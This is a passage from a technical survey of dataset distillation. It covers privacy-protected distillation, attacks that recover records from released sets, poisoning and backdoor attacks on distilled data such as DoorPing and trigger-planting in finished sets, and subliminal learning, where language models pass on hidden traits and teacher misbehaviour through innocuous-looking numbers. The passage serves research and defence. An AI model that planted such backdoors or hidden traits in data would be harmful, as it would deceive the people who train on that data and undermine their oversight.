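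Each additional noisy average reveals a little more about the real records. Under the simplest rule, the values of $\epsilon$ add up, so ten averages at $\epsilon=0.1$ give a total of 1. Zheng and colleagues use a tighter calculation that also accounts for the random batches. Once the noise has been added, further computation doesn't weaken the guarantee as long as it doesn't use the real records again, so users can train as many models as they like on a private distilled set.

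### Accuracy at a stated privacy level

Two earlier methods add noise to what they compute from the real images. PSG adds it to the gradients, and NDPDC adds it to the features. Both need a fresh noisy average for every update of the synthetic images, so longer optimisation requires more noise. Dosser, by Zheng and colleagues, collects 10,000 noisy averages and then reuses them for 200,000 updates. It also reduces the network's 2,048 features to the 500 directions in which images vary most, so that noise enters fewer dimensions. For CIFAR-10, it finds these directions with 1,000 pictures from Stable Diffusion, a public image generator. With ten images per class and $\epsilon=1$, accuracy was 41.7% with neither change, 47.7% with reuse alone, 46.5% with fewer dimensions alone, and 50.6% with both.

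The table gives accuracies at $\epsilon=1$ and $\delta=10^{-5}$. A slash separates the results for 10 and 50 images per class. "Packing" stores several small pictures in each synthetic image.

| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Private version of KIP | 25.8 / 13.8% | 16.8 / 9.5% |
| PSG | 78.6% / – | 33.6% / – |
| NDPDC | 93.1 / 94.1% | 39.4 / 42.3% |
| Dosser | 95.3 / 96.4% | 44.2 / 49.1% |
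| Dosser with packing | 96.4 / 96.7% | 50.6 / 52.3% |
| Distribution matching, not private | 97.8 / 99.2% | 52.1 / 60.6% |

Zheng and colleagues emphasise that Dosser comes within 1.5 points of non-private distribution matching on CIFAR-10 with ten images per class, but only Dosser uses packing in that comparison. Without packing, the gap is 7.9 points with ten images per class and 11.5 points with 50.

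*DP-GENG* reports higher accuracy with 50 images per class, 55.9% at $\epsilon=1$ and 65.5% at $\epsilon=10$. In its tests, the membership attack identified 0.82% of members with the non-private set and 0.10% at $\epsilon=1$, no more than guessing would.

Anyone who needs only one model can get higher accuracy by training it privately on the original records. *End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (2026) lists 56.4% on CIFAR-10 for DP-SGD at $\epsilon=1$, and 82.96% for its own method. *Private Prediction via PAC Privacy* (2026) cites 94.7%, also at $\epsilon=1$, for a network pretrained on ImageNet. Dosser also uses public images, through Stable Diffusion, so outside knowledge explains only part of the difference. The advantage of a private distilled set is that it can be used to train many models without further privacy loss, whereas each new DP-SGD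 run on the same records adds to the total loss.

Public images also help less with specialised data. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that Dosser needs images similar to the private ones, which a public generator may not supply for medical scans. The alternative is to train a generator privately on the same private images, as they did for MNIST, where this used a fifth of the privacy budget.

### Private text

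GRADMM, the method by Nguyen and colleagues that generates readable text to match a language model's gradient, also has a private version. It clips the gradient of each real text to a length of 1, averages the results and adds noise. The privacy guarantee, with $\epsilon=0.05$ and $\delta=10^{-4}$, is much stricter than in the image experiments. Because GRADMM matches gradients only at the pretrained weights, it can use the same noisy average throughout the optimisation.

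The table gives accuracies from the conference version of the paper, which differ slightly from those in another version.

| Dataset and number of texts | GRADMM, not private | GRADMM, $\epsilon=0.05$ | Prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, 5 | 86.5% | 84.2% | 71.6% |
| SST-2, 100 | 89.7% | 88.6% | 87.5% |
| Tweet emotions, 5 | 83.8% | 80.4% | 70.7% |
| Tweet emotions, 100 | 86.5% | 83.9% | 84.2% |
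| Rotten Tomatoes, 5 | 82.2% | 82.4% | 72.6% |
| Rotten Tomatoes, 100 | 85.0% | 83.2% | 81.3% |

Privacy protection lowers the score by at most 3.4 points here. With 100 texts, however, the private version scores within two points of prompting, which uses no private data.

Nguyen and colleagues also ran the private version on as few as five real texts. With so few, the formula gives noise with a standard deviation of about 17 in every coordinate, while the clipped gradient has a total length of at most 1. This noise hides almost everything about the five texts, so the synthetic texts' accuracy must come mainly from the language model that keeps them fluent and the filter that checks their categories. The filter relies on a few labelled examples, and if these come from the private data, the noise in the gradient does not protect them.

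A membership attack on models trained on the SST-2 texts had an advantage of −2.5% with the noise and −2.9% without it. Nguyen and colleagues take this as evidence that even the non-private version protects privacy well. But the attack is the same kind of average-case test that Carlini and colleagues criticised, and its results here did not distinguish the version with a strict privacy guarantee from the version with none.

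### An attack on released sets

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Black Box into White Box*, attack the distilled set itself. Their attacker has the released images and some similar public data, but does not know which method or proxy model produced the images. The attack has three stages:

1. The attacker makes many distilled sets from the public data with different methods and architectures, trains the same network on each, and records how its loss falls. A classifier learns to recognise the method and the proxy's architecture from these loss curves.
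2. The attacker trains a model with the recognised architecture on the released set. A second classifier uses the outputs of all its layers to predict whether a given record was in the original data.
3. A diffusion model learns to generate images that the attacker's model assigns to a chosen category and that would train it in much the same way as the released set.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues report that all three stages succeed against datasets distilled by trajectory matching and four of its variants. The first stage shows that the distilled images carry traces of the proxy model used to make them, so dependence on that model is a privacy problem as well as a practical one.

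The evidence that the attack recovers people's records is weaker. Chen, Zhu and colleagues count a generated image as recovered if a model trained on the real data assigns it to the intended category, so any new photograph of a cat could count. They also measure how close the generated images are to real ones, but only in the model's features. For public data, they use CINIC-10, which includes CIFAR-10's images, to attack CIFAR-10, and ImageNet to attack its subset Tiny-ImageNet. Unless they removed the shared images, the attacker already had some of the private records.

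### Leaks through labels and generators

Adding noise to the matched features does not protect information that reaches the distilled set through soft labels. These labels come from a teacher that has usually trained on every real record. *Leaky Students* (2026) cites earlier findings that knowledge distillation can expose which records the teacher trained on, and experiments have shown that soft labels can pass on specific memorised facts. If the teacher was trained without privacy protection, adding its labels to a private set of images removes the privacy guarantee. One remedy is to make the labels private too. In *Private Prediction via PAC Privacy*, a model trained on CIFAR-10 labels 210,000 images from outside that dataset, using a mechanism that limits what each label reveals about the training data. The limit is defined under PAC privacy, a different formal standard from differential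 privacy. A student trained on these labels can reveal no more about the training data than the labels do.

Image generators raise the same problem if they were trained on the private records, or if a method adjusts their inputs to fit those records. Li and colleagues mention privacy-sensitive uses as a benefit of distilled sets, but their method matches the statistics of the real images' latent codes without clipping or added noise. If a category contains only one record, the mean code that the method matches is that record's own code.

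## Poisoned and backdoored distilled data

The outer loss determines what a model learns from distilled data. Normally it measures the trained model's errors on correctly labelled real examples. If an attacker replaces it with a loss that rewards a particular mistake, the same program produces data that trains models to make that mistake. Researchers call this *data poisoning*.

### Harmful outer losses

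Wang and colleagues tried this in their 2018 paper. They wanted a well-trained classifier to mistake one category, $a$, for another, $b$, while still classifying everything else correctly. Their objective was

$$\min_{S,\eta}\;\mathbb{E}_{\theta_0\sim p(\theta_0)}\Big[\ell_{a\to b}\big(T,\;\theta_0-\eta\,\nabla_{\theta_0}\ell(S,\theta_0)\big)\Big]$$

The loss changes only in $\ell_{a\to b}$, which is the ordinary classification loss with every real example of category $a$ relabelled as $b$. The starting weights $\theta_0$ now come from fully trained networks. Wang and colleagues optimised the images over 2,000 such networks. One gradient step on the finished images then caused the intended confusion in networks not used in the optimisation, so the attacker did not need to know the victim's exact weights.

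They compared these images with real images of category $a$ labelled $b$. On MNIST, some sets of mislabelled real images worked about as well as the optimised ones. On CIFAR-10, the optimised images changed far more predictions than any of the mislabelled sets. The attack suits a system that keeps learning from incoming data, where an attacker might control the input for a single update.

Wang and colleagues measured the damage immediately after that update, but later training might repair it. Suppose the one-weight model has learned the correct weight of 3, with a learning rate of 0.5. One step on the false point $(1,-9)$ moves the weight to −3, but three steps on the true point $(1,3)$ bring it back to 2.25.

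Engstrom and colleagues set themselves a harder task, which was to make a classifier worse at everything by changing a small part of a large training set. With $Z$ for the examples the attacker may change, $R$ for the rest of the training data and $V$ for a set of validation images, the attacker looks for

$$\max_Z\;\ell\big(V,\,A(Z\cup R)\big)$$

where $A$ is again the training algorithm. They let the attacker change 1,000 of 40,000 CIFAR-10 training images, or 2.5%. The changed images began as ordinary photographs. In each round, a new network trained from random weights on the whole set, and REPLAY calculated how changes to the pixels and labels of the 1,000 examples would raise the validation loss.

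Test accuracy fell from 92.0% to 78.1%, below the 83.3% that a single-layer network reaches on clean data. The best earlier attack, Gradient Cancelling, finds a bad model and then looks for data that would lead training to it. It lowered accuracy only to 91.2% in this test, although its developers had reported larger drops without requiring the poisoned examples to be valid images.

The 78.1% figure comes from the smooth version of training that makes metagradients useful. When Engstrom and colleagues put the same 1,000 examples into the training set of a standard network, accuracy fell from 92.8% to 82.6%, a drop about three quarters as large. The attacker still knew the other 39,000 images and most details of the training procedure.

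Two earlier attacks use mathematics that also appears in dataset distillation, but aim to make a model misclassify one chosen image. *MetaPoison* (2020) differentiates through a few steps of training, and *Witches' Brew* (2020) aligns the gradient of the poisoned images with that of the attacker's goal.

### Why accuracy does not reveal a backdoor

A *backdoor* is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of an image. For example, suppose a model predicts $y=\theta_1x+\theta_2t$, where $t$ is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. Its training data has one normal example, $x=1$, $t=0$, $y=2$, and one poisoned example, $x=1$, $t=1$, $y=-5$. Fitting both examples gives $\theta_1=2$ and $\theta_2=-7$. Without the trigger, the model predicts $2x$ regardless of $\theta_2$, so ordinary testing can miss the backdoor.

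On inputs without the trigger, this model gives the same predictions as one trained without the poisoned example. Further training on normal data would not remove the backdoor, because the gradient for $\theta_2$ is zero whenever $t=0$. In a real network, normal and triggered inputs share most of the weights, so the backdoor is less separate from the model's normal behaviour.

Researchers report the *attack success rate*, which is the share of triggered test images that the model assigns to the attacker's chosen category, and normal accuracy, which is the share of untouched test images that it classifies correctly.

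An attacker can plant a backdoor at three points, which require different kinds of access:

| Attacker | What the attacker needs | What the attacker can do without |
|---|---|---|
| The party that distils the data | Access to the real data and control of the distillation | Control of the final model's training |
| Someone who poisons the original data | A way to add altered, mislabelled examples to it | Control of the distillation or of later training |
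| Someone who alters a finished set | The distilled set and a way to pass on the altered copy | The real data and knowledge of the distillation method |

### Backdoors planted before or during distillation

Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation*, studied the threat from a malicious company that distils data for customers or sells finished sets. They first tried the obvious attack of adding a trigger to 1% of a finished set. In a CIFAR-10 set of 100 images, that is one image, and the attack success rate was only 15.2%.

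In their next attack, they put a white two-by-two-pixel patch on 1% of the real images, changed their labels to the target category, and then ran an unmodified distillation method. An outsider who slipped the same images into the original data would get the same result, so this experiment also covers the second attacker in the table.

The third attack, DoorPing, adjusts its trigger patch in every round of distillation so that the patch strongly activates the current proxy model. It then updates the distilled images using real data that contains the new patch. The aim is to find a trigger whose effect survives the compression.

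The table gives attack success rates for ten images per class, with the fixed trigger first and DoorPing second. The final model has the same architecture as the proxy. ConvNet is a small convolutional network, STL10 contains photographs in ten categories, and SVHN contains photographs of house numbers.

| Distillation method and proxy | FashionMNIST | CIFAR-10 | STL10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
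| 2018 method, AlexNet | 10.3 / 100% | 69.2 / 99.9% | 12.3 / 99.9% | 79.7 / 97.0% |
| 2018 method, ConvNet | 12.6 / 100% | 10.5 / 100% | 13.6 / 100% | 71.2 / 100% |
| Gradient matching, AlexNet | 11.8 / 100% | 13.3 / 100% | 9.8 / 81.1% | 33.3 / 69.3% |
| Gradient matching, ConvNet | 10.2 / 100% | 11.3 / 100% | 9.3 / 98.1% | 43.0 / 100% |

The fixed trigger's success rate was below 14% in 11 of the 16 cases, and models trained on clean distilled data already gave rates of 4 to 12%. These results don't support Liu and colleagues' claim that the trigger generally performs well. Distillation therefore often filters out a simple trigger, at least when only 1% of the data is poisoned. Poisoning half the images raised the rate in one of the failed cases to 99%.

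DoorPing succeeded in almost every setting tested and had little effect on normal accuracy. AlexNet trained on CIFAR-10 images distilled with the 2018 method had a normal accuracy of 64.9% with clean data and 63.5% with the backdoor. On CIFAR-100, the attack's success rates were above 90%. Some of the models were too inaccurate to be of much use, however. The ConvNet trained on gradient-matched SVHN images classified only 20.3% of normal images correctly, and it was no more accurate when trained on a clean set.

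DoorPing failed when gradient matching distilled the data to one image per class, with success rates between 9% and 28%. Its success rates were at least 99.7% when the 2018 method produced the same number of images.

### Whether the backdoor reaches other architectures

A seller of distilled data may not know which network a customer will train, a case Liu and colleagues also tested. The next table shows DoorPing's results for CIFAR-10, with the attack success rate first and normal accuracy second.

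| Final model | 2018 method, AlexNet proxy | Gradient matching, AlexNet proxy | Gradient matching, ConvNet proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 99.9 / 63.5% | 100 / 36.4% | 100 / 30.1% |
| ConvNet | 47.1 / 21.4% | 10.8 / 28.7% | 100 / 30.8% |
| VGG-11 | 38.5 / 9.7% | 100 / 31.2% | 100 / 28.7% |

Data distilled with the 2018 method did not work on other architectures. VGG-11 trained on it did no better than chance on normal images, so a customer would notice and throw the data away. With gradient matching and a ConvNet proxy, the backdoor transferred completely, and it did on the other three datasets too.

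Liu and colleagues suggest that gradient matching preserves the trigger better because it captures the original data in a way that depends less on the model. This can't be the whole explanation, because a backdoor can apparently be lost in transfer even when the useful content of the data survives. Gradient-matched images made with AlexNet trained a ConvNet to 28.7% normal accuracy, close to what the ConvNet's own images gave, but the trigger had almost no effect on the ConvNet.

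### Altering a finished distilled set

In *Dark Distillation*, Yang, Yan and colleagues (2025) consider an attacker who intercepts a clean distilled set and passes on an altered copy. They call this scenario more realistic than earlier threat models because owners have little reason to sabotage their own data. But the company that distils the data may not be its owner, which is the case Liu and colleagues had in mind.

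This attacker has none of the real photographs on which the trigger must eventually work, so the attack makes substitutes. It trains a model on the distilled set and generates, for each category, a few images that the model assigns to that category. These need not look like photographs, as long as the model's internal features for them resemble its features for real images. The attack then changes the distilled set using a loss with two parts. One part rewards a response to the trigger on the substitute images, and the other keeps training close to the course it would have taken on the clean set, to preserve normal accuracy.

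Yang, Yan and colleagues report that the attack worked with a variety of datasets, distillation methods, final architectures and training procedures, and sometimes took less than a minute. To show that the substitutes resemble real images, they plot the features of both for MNIST, and the two sets overlap closely. MNIST is a very easy dataset, so the plot is weak evidence about harder ones. The same researchers published *Poisoned Distillation*, further work on backdooring distilled sets without the raw data, at the AI conference AAAI in 2026.

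### Inspection and other defences

Tampering is hard to spot by eye in a distilled set, even one of 100 images that anybody can look through in a few minutes. Harmless distilled images can look like random noise, so a strange appearance is not evidence of tampering. In Liu and colleagues' examples, the images made with DoorPing looked much like those from clean distillation, and the trigger was not recognisable in them.

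Readable data is no easier to judge. Thrush and colleagues used rephrased Wikipedia text to draw a small image in GPT-2's weights, and the text still reads like ordinary rephrasing. Subliminal learning can also pass on a trait that nobody planted.

Liu and colleagues also tested nine existing defences and report that none effectively stopped their attacks. DoorPing is hard to defend against partly because it produces a series of triggers, and the final model may respond to many of them. In one case, a trigger from the first ten rounds still worked every time on a model trained on the images from round 400. A defence that blocks one trigger would leave the others active.

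The clipping and noise used for differential privacy limit the effect of each record, but the guarantee weakens as the number of poisoned records grows. One per cent of CIFAR-10's training set is 500 images, and a guarantee of $\epsilon=1$ for one record becomes $\epsilon=500$ for 500 of them, which is too weak to rule out any attack.

Users can get some protection without detecting the backdoor. If the owner publishes a checksum, a short code calculated from the file, users can tell whether somebody has altered the set since its release. This works against the attacker that Yang, Yan and colleagues describe, as long as users get the checksum from a source the attacker doesn't control. It doesn't help if the distiller is malicious or the original data was poisoned, because the checksum would then match the poisoned set.

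### Marking a distilled set for copyright

A planted effect can also help an owner prove that a distilled set was used without permission. Engstrom and colleagues mention a related use of poisoning, making published data unsuitable for unauthorised training. Existing methods for marking ordinary datasets often plant a backdoor and check whether a suspect model responds to the trigger, but this leaves every legitimate user with a backdoored model.

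Liang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Compression to Accountability*, propose a mark called SubPopMark that is meant to be harmless. It can be added to a finished set without the real data or any knowledge of how the set was made. For each category, the program optimises a faint pattern and adds it to some of that category's images, leaving the labels unchanged. A model trained on the marked set should then become better at classifying test images that contain the patterns. The owner looks at the difference

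$$G(\theta)=\text{acc}(\text{normal images})-\text{acc}(\text{marked images})$$

which should be close to zero for most models and clearly negative for a model trained on the marked set. To reach a decision, the owner compares the suspicious model's accuracies with those of reference models whose training data is known. This requires only the model's answers, not its weights.

The table shows accuracies for gradient-matched CIFAR-10 images with 50 images per class. The first number is for normal test images and the second for marked ones.

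| Share of distilled images marked | Model trained on the unmarked set | Model trained on the marked set |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56.5 / 54.0% | 56.0 / 79.8% |
| 20% | 56.6 / 56.4% | 48.9 / 95.9% |
| 30% | 55.4 / 53.2% | 44.6 / 98.3% |

With 10% of the images marked, the difference is easy to see and normal accuracy barely drops. Heavier marking lowers normal accuracy by up to 11 points.

The claim that the mark is harmless needs more testing. In these tests, each marked image contains the pattern of its correct category. A model that classifies 44.6% of normal images correctly but 98.3% of marked ones must be relying largely on the pattern. Somebody who knew the pattern for cats could probably add it to a picture of a dog and make the model classify it as a cat, so the pattern would act as a backdoor trigger. Liang and colleagues keep the labels correct during marking, but this alone doesn't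 rule out such misuse.

The mark is also less reliable on some architectures. Liang and colleagues optimised the patterns with a ConvNet. On FashionMNIST, with 50 gradient-matched images per class, they correctly decided whether a model had trained on the marked set in 99% of cases for a ConvNet but only 50% for ResNet-18. Guessing would give about the same result as the latter if half the tested models had trained on the marked set. Across all the convolutional networks and datasets, the success rate ranged from 28% to 100%, and on CIFAR-100 it was usually above 90%.

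A second, user-specific pattern is meant to show who leaked a set. The program generates it from a secret key, so each user gets a slightly different copy. In a test with ten users on CIFAR-10, every model responded most strongly to the pattern of the user whose copy it had trained on. Across a wider range of tests, the method identified the right user in 9% to 100% of cases. An owner would need to know how often the method identifies the wrong user before using such a result as evidence.

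## How model-generated data can pass on traits it does not mention

Subliminal learning occurs when a student model acquires a trait of its teacher by training on output with no evident connection to that trait. Cloud, Le and colleagues reported it in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). They gave a language model a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) that included "You love owls", and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then trained a fresh copy of the same model on those numbers. According to *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026), the copy chose owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than the original model did. Cloud and colleagues also fine-tuned a teacher to behave badly in many situations. Training on its number sequences passed on this behaviour too, even with the numbers that have negative associations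 removed.

Unlike dataset distillation, the number experiment has no outer loop to optimise the data. The teacher generates answers, and the researchers discard unsuitable ones but don't measure the effect on the student until training is over. The procedure is closer to knowledge distillation, except that the student trains on text sampled from the teacher, not on the teacher's probabilities.

### The number-sequence experiment

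Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with models whose weights are public. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Put the trait in the teacher's system prompt and ask it to continue a sequence such as 378, 232, 489, 550.
2. Discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators, and keep 10,000 of the rest.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the original model on these, without the trait in its system prompt.
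4. Ask the student 50 questions such as "What is your favorite animal?", 100 times each, and count how often the animal appears in the answers.

The results vary a lot, even for one model and one animal. Three studies used Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, with a teacher prompted to love cats. Nief and colleagues' students mentioned cats in 39% of answers in one of the more successful settings. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 68% over six runs, and *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports 91%. The untrained model's rate was below 10% in all three studies. In Li and colleagues' study, a student trained on numbers from a teacher without the cat prompt chose cats only 2.9% of the time, so training on numbers does not produce the preference by itself.

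Reading the numbers is not enough to reveal the trait. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues put hundreds or thousands of the examples into a model's prompt instead of training it on them, and the model could not identify the animal.

### Why imitation moves the student towards the teacher

Part of the explanation is simple mathematics. Suppose that teacher and student start from the same weights $\theta_0$, and that the teacher's training has moved it by a small amount to $\theta_0+\Delta$. Let $f(\theta)$ be a model's outputs on the unrelated inputs, and let $J$ contain the derivatives of those outputs with respect to the weights at $\theta_0$. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J\Delta$. If the student minimises half the squared difference, its first gradient step is

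$$\theta_1-\theta_0\approx\eta\,J^{\top}J\Delta$$

The product of this step with the teacher's own change is

$$\Delta^{\top}(\theta_1-\theta_0)\approx\eta\,\Delta^{\top}J^{\top}J\Delta=\eta\,\|J\Delta\|^2$$

A squared length is never negative, so for small changes the student cannot move against the teacher's direction of change. If the teacher's change came from one small gradient step on some loss, the student's step also lowers that loss or leaves it the same. The inputs used for imitation don't have to resemble the teacher's training data, but the teacher's outputs on them must have changed.

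A simple example is a model with two weights, $y=ax_1+bx_2$. The teacher and student both start with $a=b=0$. The teacher trains on the input $(1,0)$ and ends at the weights $(0.2,\,0)$. The student never sees that input and trains only on the teacher's answer to $(1,1)$, which is 0.2. With a learning rate of 0.5, one step moves the student's weights to $(0.1,\,0.1)$. The dot product of this step and the teacher's change is 0.02, or $0.5\times0.2^2$, which matches the formula. The student's answer to $(1,0)$ has risen from 0 to 0.1, half as much as the teacher's.

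Further training on $(1,1)$ has no effect, because the two models now give the same output for it. One more step on the input $(1,-1)$ takes the student to $(0.2,\,0)$, an exact copy of the teacher. Starting with the input $(0,1)$ would have left the student unchanged, since the teacher's output for it never changed.

It matters that the student and teacher start from the same weights. If the student starts at $(0,1)$ instead, its answer to $(1,1)$ is 1 while the teacher's is 0.2. The same imitation step takes it to $(-0.4,\,0.6)$, and its answer to $(1,0)$ falls from 0 to −0.4. The student has moved closer to the teacher overall, but most of the difference between them came from their starting weights, not from what the teacher learned. The problem is worse in real networks, because two networks can do the same job with their neurons in a different order, in which case their weights do not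 correspond.

The squared length in this argument can be positive but tiny. The argument also concerns only the overall direction of the change, so a particular behaviour can still move the wrong way. For example, when the student reaches $(0.1,\,0.1)$, its answer to $(1,-2)$ has fallen by 0.1, although the teacher's answer to that input rose by 0.2. Over many steps $J$ changes, and the approximation may fail. If the student is trained with Adam, which rescales the step for each weight, the sign is no longer guaranteed.

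Language models raise two further problems. First, the student is trained on sampled tokens instead of the teacher's full output probabilities. On average, this pushes the student in the same direction as matching the probabilities would, but each sample adds noise and the filter changes the mixture of samples. The second, more basic problem is that a teacher which differs from the student only in its system prompt has the same weights, so its $\Delta$ is zero. The argument covers such a teacher only if the prompt affects its outputs in roughly the way a small change of weights would.

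### Tests on small networks

Li and colleagues tested the argument in a setting without language that Cloud and colleagues had introduced. Their network has ten outputs for the digits and several extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher trains on MNIST using only the digit outputs, but its extra outputs also change because they depend on the same hidden layer. The student then learns to match the teacher's extra outputs on images of random noise. Although it never trained on a digit or a label, the student classified 75.2% of MNIST digits correctly when it shared the teacher's starting weights. With different starting weights, it scored 9.5%, about chance.

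Almost all of the transfer went through the shared hidden layer. Accuracy was 73.1% when Li and colleagues trained only the student's hidden layer, but it stayed at 8.4% when they trained only the weights of the extra outputs.

Their analysis, which they call a kernel account, follows a student update through to the digit outputs. Let $g$ be the gradient of the teacher's loss with respect to its digit outputs, and $\eta_T$ the teacher's learning rate. For one teacher step and one student step on single examples, the student's digit outputs change by about

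$$-\eta\,\eta_T\,MM^{\top}g$$

The matrix $M$ measures how strongly a change to the extra outputs on a noise image affects the digit outputs on a real one. Since $g^{\top}MM^{\top}g=\|M^{\top}g\|^2$, the student's change cannot increase the teacher's loss. This is the same square as before, calculated for outputs instead of weights. Because $M$ has one column for each extra output, a student trained on very few of them should learn little about digits. In the experiment, accuracy rose steeply as the number of extra outputs increased from one, and levelled off between five and ten.

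The explanation is weaker for many training steps, because Li and colleagues assume that interference from other training examples averages out. Their measurements fit this assumption. Individual steps were noisy, but they consistently moved the student in the right direction when the models shared a starting point.

In *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, Zhang and Chen (2026) used ordinary networks as controls for simulated quantum ones, and these controls show where the local argument stops working. As the teacher's learning rate went up, the student at first improved with the teacher, then got worse once the teacher had moved too far from their shared starting point.

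They also tested whether a student would pick up a change that the matched outputs might not reveal. They trained a network on MNIST and FashionMNIST, then made a teacher by training it further with the labels for trousers and sandals swapped. The student started from the same original network and matched only the teacher's digit outputs on images of digits. In a small fully connected network, the student swapped trousers and sandals at 41% of the teacher's rate, with a standard error of 16 points. The transfer was weaker in wider fully connected networks and close to zero in two convolutional networks, so sharing a starting point is not sufficient for the change to transfer.

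### Soft labels and memorised examples

A student model learns more from a teacher's complete probabilities, called soft labels, than from sampled answers. Hinton and colleagues' student recognised 3s that it had never trained on, but a 3 shares strokes with other digits, so the student could learn a general pattern. A memorised example may have no such pattern. In *Dataset distillation for memorized data* (2025), Behrens and Zdeborová studied whether soft labels can also convey knowledge of memorised examples. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, summarise the result as showing that knowledge distillation can transmit information about memorised examples that the student has not seen.

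The two-weight model suggests how this is possible. The teacher's exact answers to two inputs determined both of its weights, and therefore its answers to all other inputs, whether it had memorised those answers or worked them out from a pattern. If the student had learned only that both answers were positive, any weights with $a$ larger than the absolute value of $b$ would have fitted. A large network has far more weights, so a small set of soft labels cannot determine them all, but it can still carry information about the teacher's answers to other inputs.

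This kind of leakage is related to subliminal learning but does not show the same effect. Here the student receives the teacher's probabilities for the task itself, whereas in the number experiment it receives sampled numbers and picks up a preference about animals.

### LoRA rank and the system prompt

Most experiments on open language models fine-tune the student with LoRA, short for "low-rank adaptation". It leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. For a weight matrix $W_0$, the new matrix is

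$$W=W_0+\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

Here $B$ has $r$ columns and $A$ has $r$ rows, where $r$ is the *rank*, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the addition. A 3,584 by 3,584 matrix contains 12.8 million weights, but at rank 8 LoRA trains only 57,344 numbers for it. A low rank limits how many independent changes training can make.

Nief and colleagues found that the transfer was strongest at intermediate LoRA ranks and weak or absent at very low and very high ones. The best rank depended on the animal. It was 8 for cats, while no rank worked for dolphins. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights without LoRA.

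The transfer also depended on the system prompts used in training and testing. The table shows the percentage of answers that mention wolves after training on numbers from a teacher prompted to love wolves. The system prompts in the table only identify the model as Qwen or ChatGPT and as a helpful assistant. Before training, the rate was 8.9%.

| Prompt in training | Prompt in testing | Rank 2 | Rank 8 | Rank 32 | Rank 128 | Rank 256 |
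|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 1.0 | 20.8 | 50.4 | 37.1 | 22.0 |
| Qwen | Empty | 11.4 | 12.9 | 12.9 | 10.8 | 10.7 |
| ChatGPT | ChatGPT | 61.0 | 97.9 | 95.7 | 36.0 | 17.9 |
| ChatGPT | Qwen | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

At rank 32, the same student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers with its training prompt and in 12.9% with an empty prompt. Even the small rise from 8.9% to 12.9% may not be evidence of the trait. Students trained under the ChatGPT prompt also mentioned wolves in 11 to 13% of answers with an empty prompt, so the empty prompt itself probably changes how often the model mentions them.

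Nief and colleagues then switched the LoRA addition on and off for individual tokens. Applying it only at the word "Qwen" in the system prompt recovered most of the effect for cats and eagles, while applying it at every other token recovered very little. When training and testing both used an empty system prompt, the effect depended on the formatting tokens that mark the parts of a conversation. A trait that appears only after certain tokens resembles a backdoor, although nobody planted a trigger in this case.

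The effect is still hard to predict. Replacing "Qwen" with "Claude" in the prompt for both training and testing raised the highest rate at any rank from 50.4% to 75.8% for wolves, but lowered it from 39.0% to 2.6% for cats. Results for Llama 3.1 also conflict, as Nief and colleagues saw almost no transfer, while Hadley and Gultepe's student models named the target animal in nearly all their answers. Hadley and Gultepe used three times as many examples and half the learning rate, among other differences.

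The title of Nief and colleagues' paper calls subliminal learning an artefact of LoRA. This claim has good support for hidden preferences in open language models. Blank and colleagues also found no transfer when they trained all the weights of the open models Qwen, Llama and OLMo. But the effect occurs without LoRA in small MNIST networks, and OpenAI does not disclose how it fine-tunes the models on which Cloud and colleagues got their strongest results. A different learning rate or training length might also produce the effect with full training, even though both groups failed to produce it.

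### Steering vectors and the choice of optimiser

Blank and colleagues explain the transfer with a *steering vector*, a fixed list of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal activations to change its behaviour. They measured the average change in the teacher's activations when its system prompt mentioned the trait, and the change in the student's activations after fine-tuning. The two changes pointed in similar directions.

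One experiment tested whether this direction causes the effect by removing it from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, with the system prompt still in place. Students trained on those numbers showed almost none of the preference. Adding the direction to a teacher without the system prompt produced numbers that passed on the preference. Undoing the learned shift in the student removed more than half of the effect.

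Adding a fixed vector to a layer's activations is the same as changing that layer's constant terms. If a system prompt works roughly like a steering vector, the prompted teacher behaves like a copy whose weights have changed slightly, and there is a $\Delta$ for the student to follow, which helps to close the gap in the local argument. This account also explains why some traits do not transfer. Across 16 animals in Qwen, the better a steering vector worked on the untrained model, the more of the preference for that animal the student acquired (correlation 0.75). Preferences for the four animals where steering had no effect did not transfer at all.

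In these experiments, transfer required Adam or a similar optimiser. Students trained with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) did not acquire the preference, even when Blank and colleagues tuned the learning rate so that both optimisers reached about the same training loss. They traced the failure to a small share of the LoRA weights, whose large gradients dominate the SGD updates and obscure the weak but consistent signal towards the trait. Students did acquire the preference when they froze the tenth of the weights with the largest gradients and trained the others at one common scale.

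Nief and colleagues, by contrast, report that SGD worked about as well as Adam. Blank and colleagues could not reproduce this with the same settings, so the optimiser's role remains unsettled. In its main tests, the Dataset Policy Gradient also worked with Adam and failed with plain gradient descent, but there the optimiser affected which texts the generator learned to write.

### Which explanation fits best

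The proposed explanations partly answer different questions. Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues (2025) traced the signal to *divergent tokens*, the few positions in the data where teachers with different preferences would choose different next tokens. According to Nief and colleagues, excluding these tokens from the student's training eliminates the effect. This agrees with the local argument, since a student has little to learn from positions where it already predicts what the teacher wrote. An earlier idea was that the model's output layer ties particular numbers to particular animals, so that making one more likely also makes the other more likely. Blank and colleagues note that Schrodi's group still found transfer after removing such numbers.

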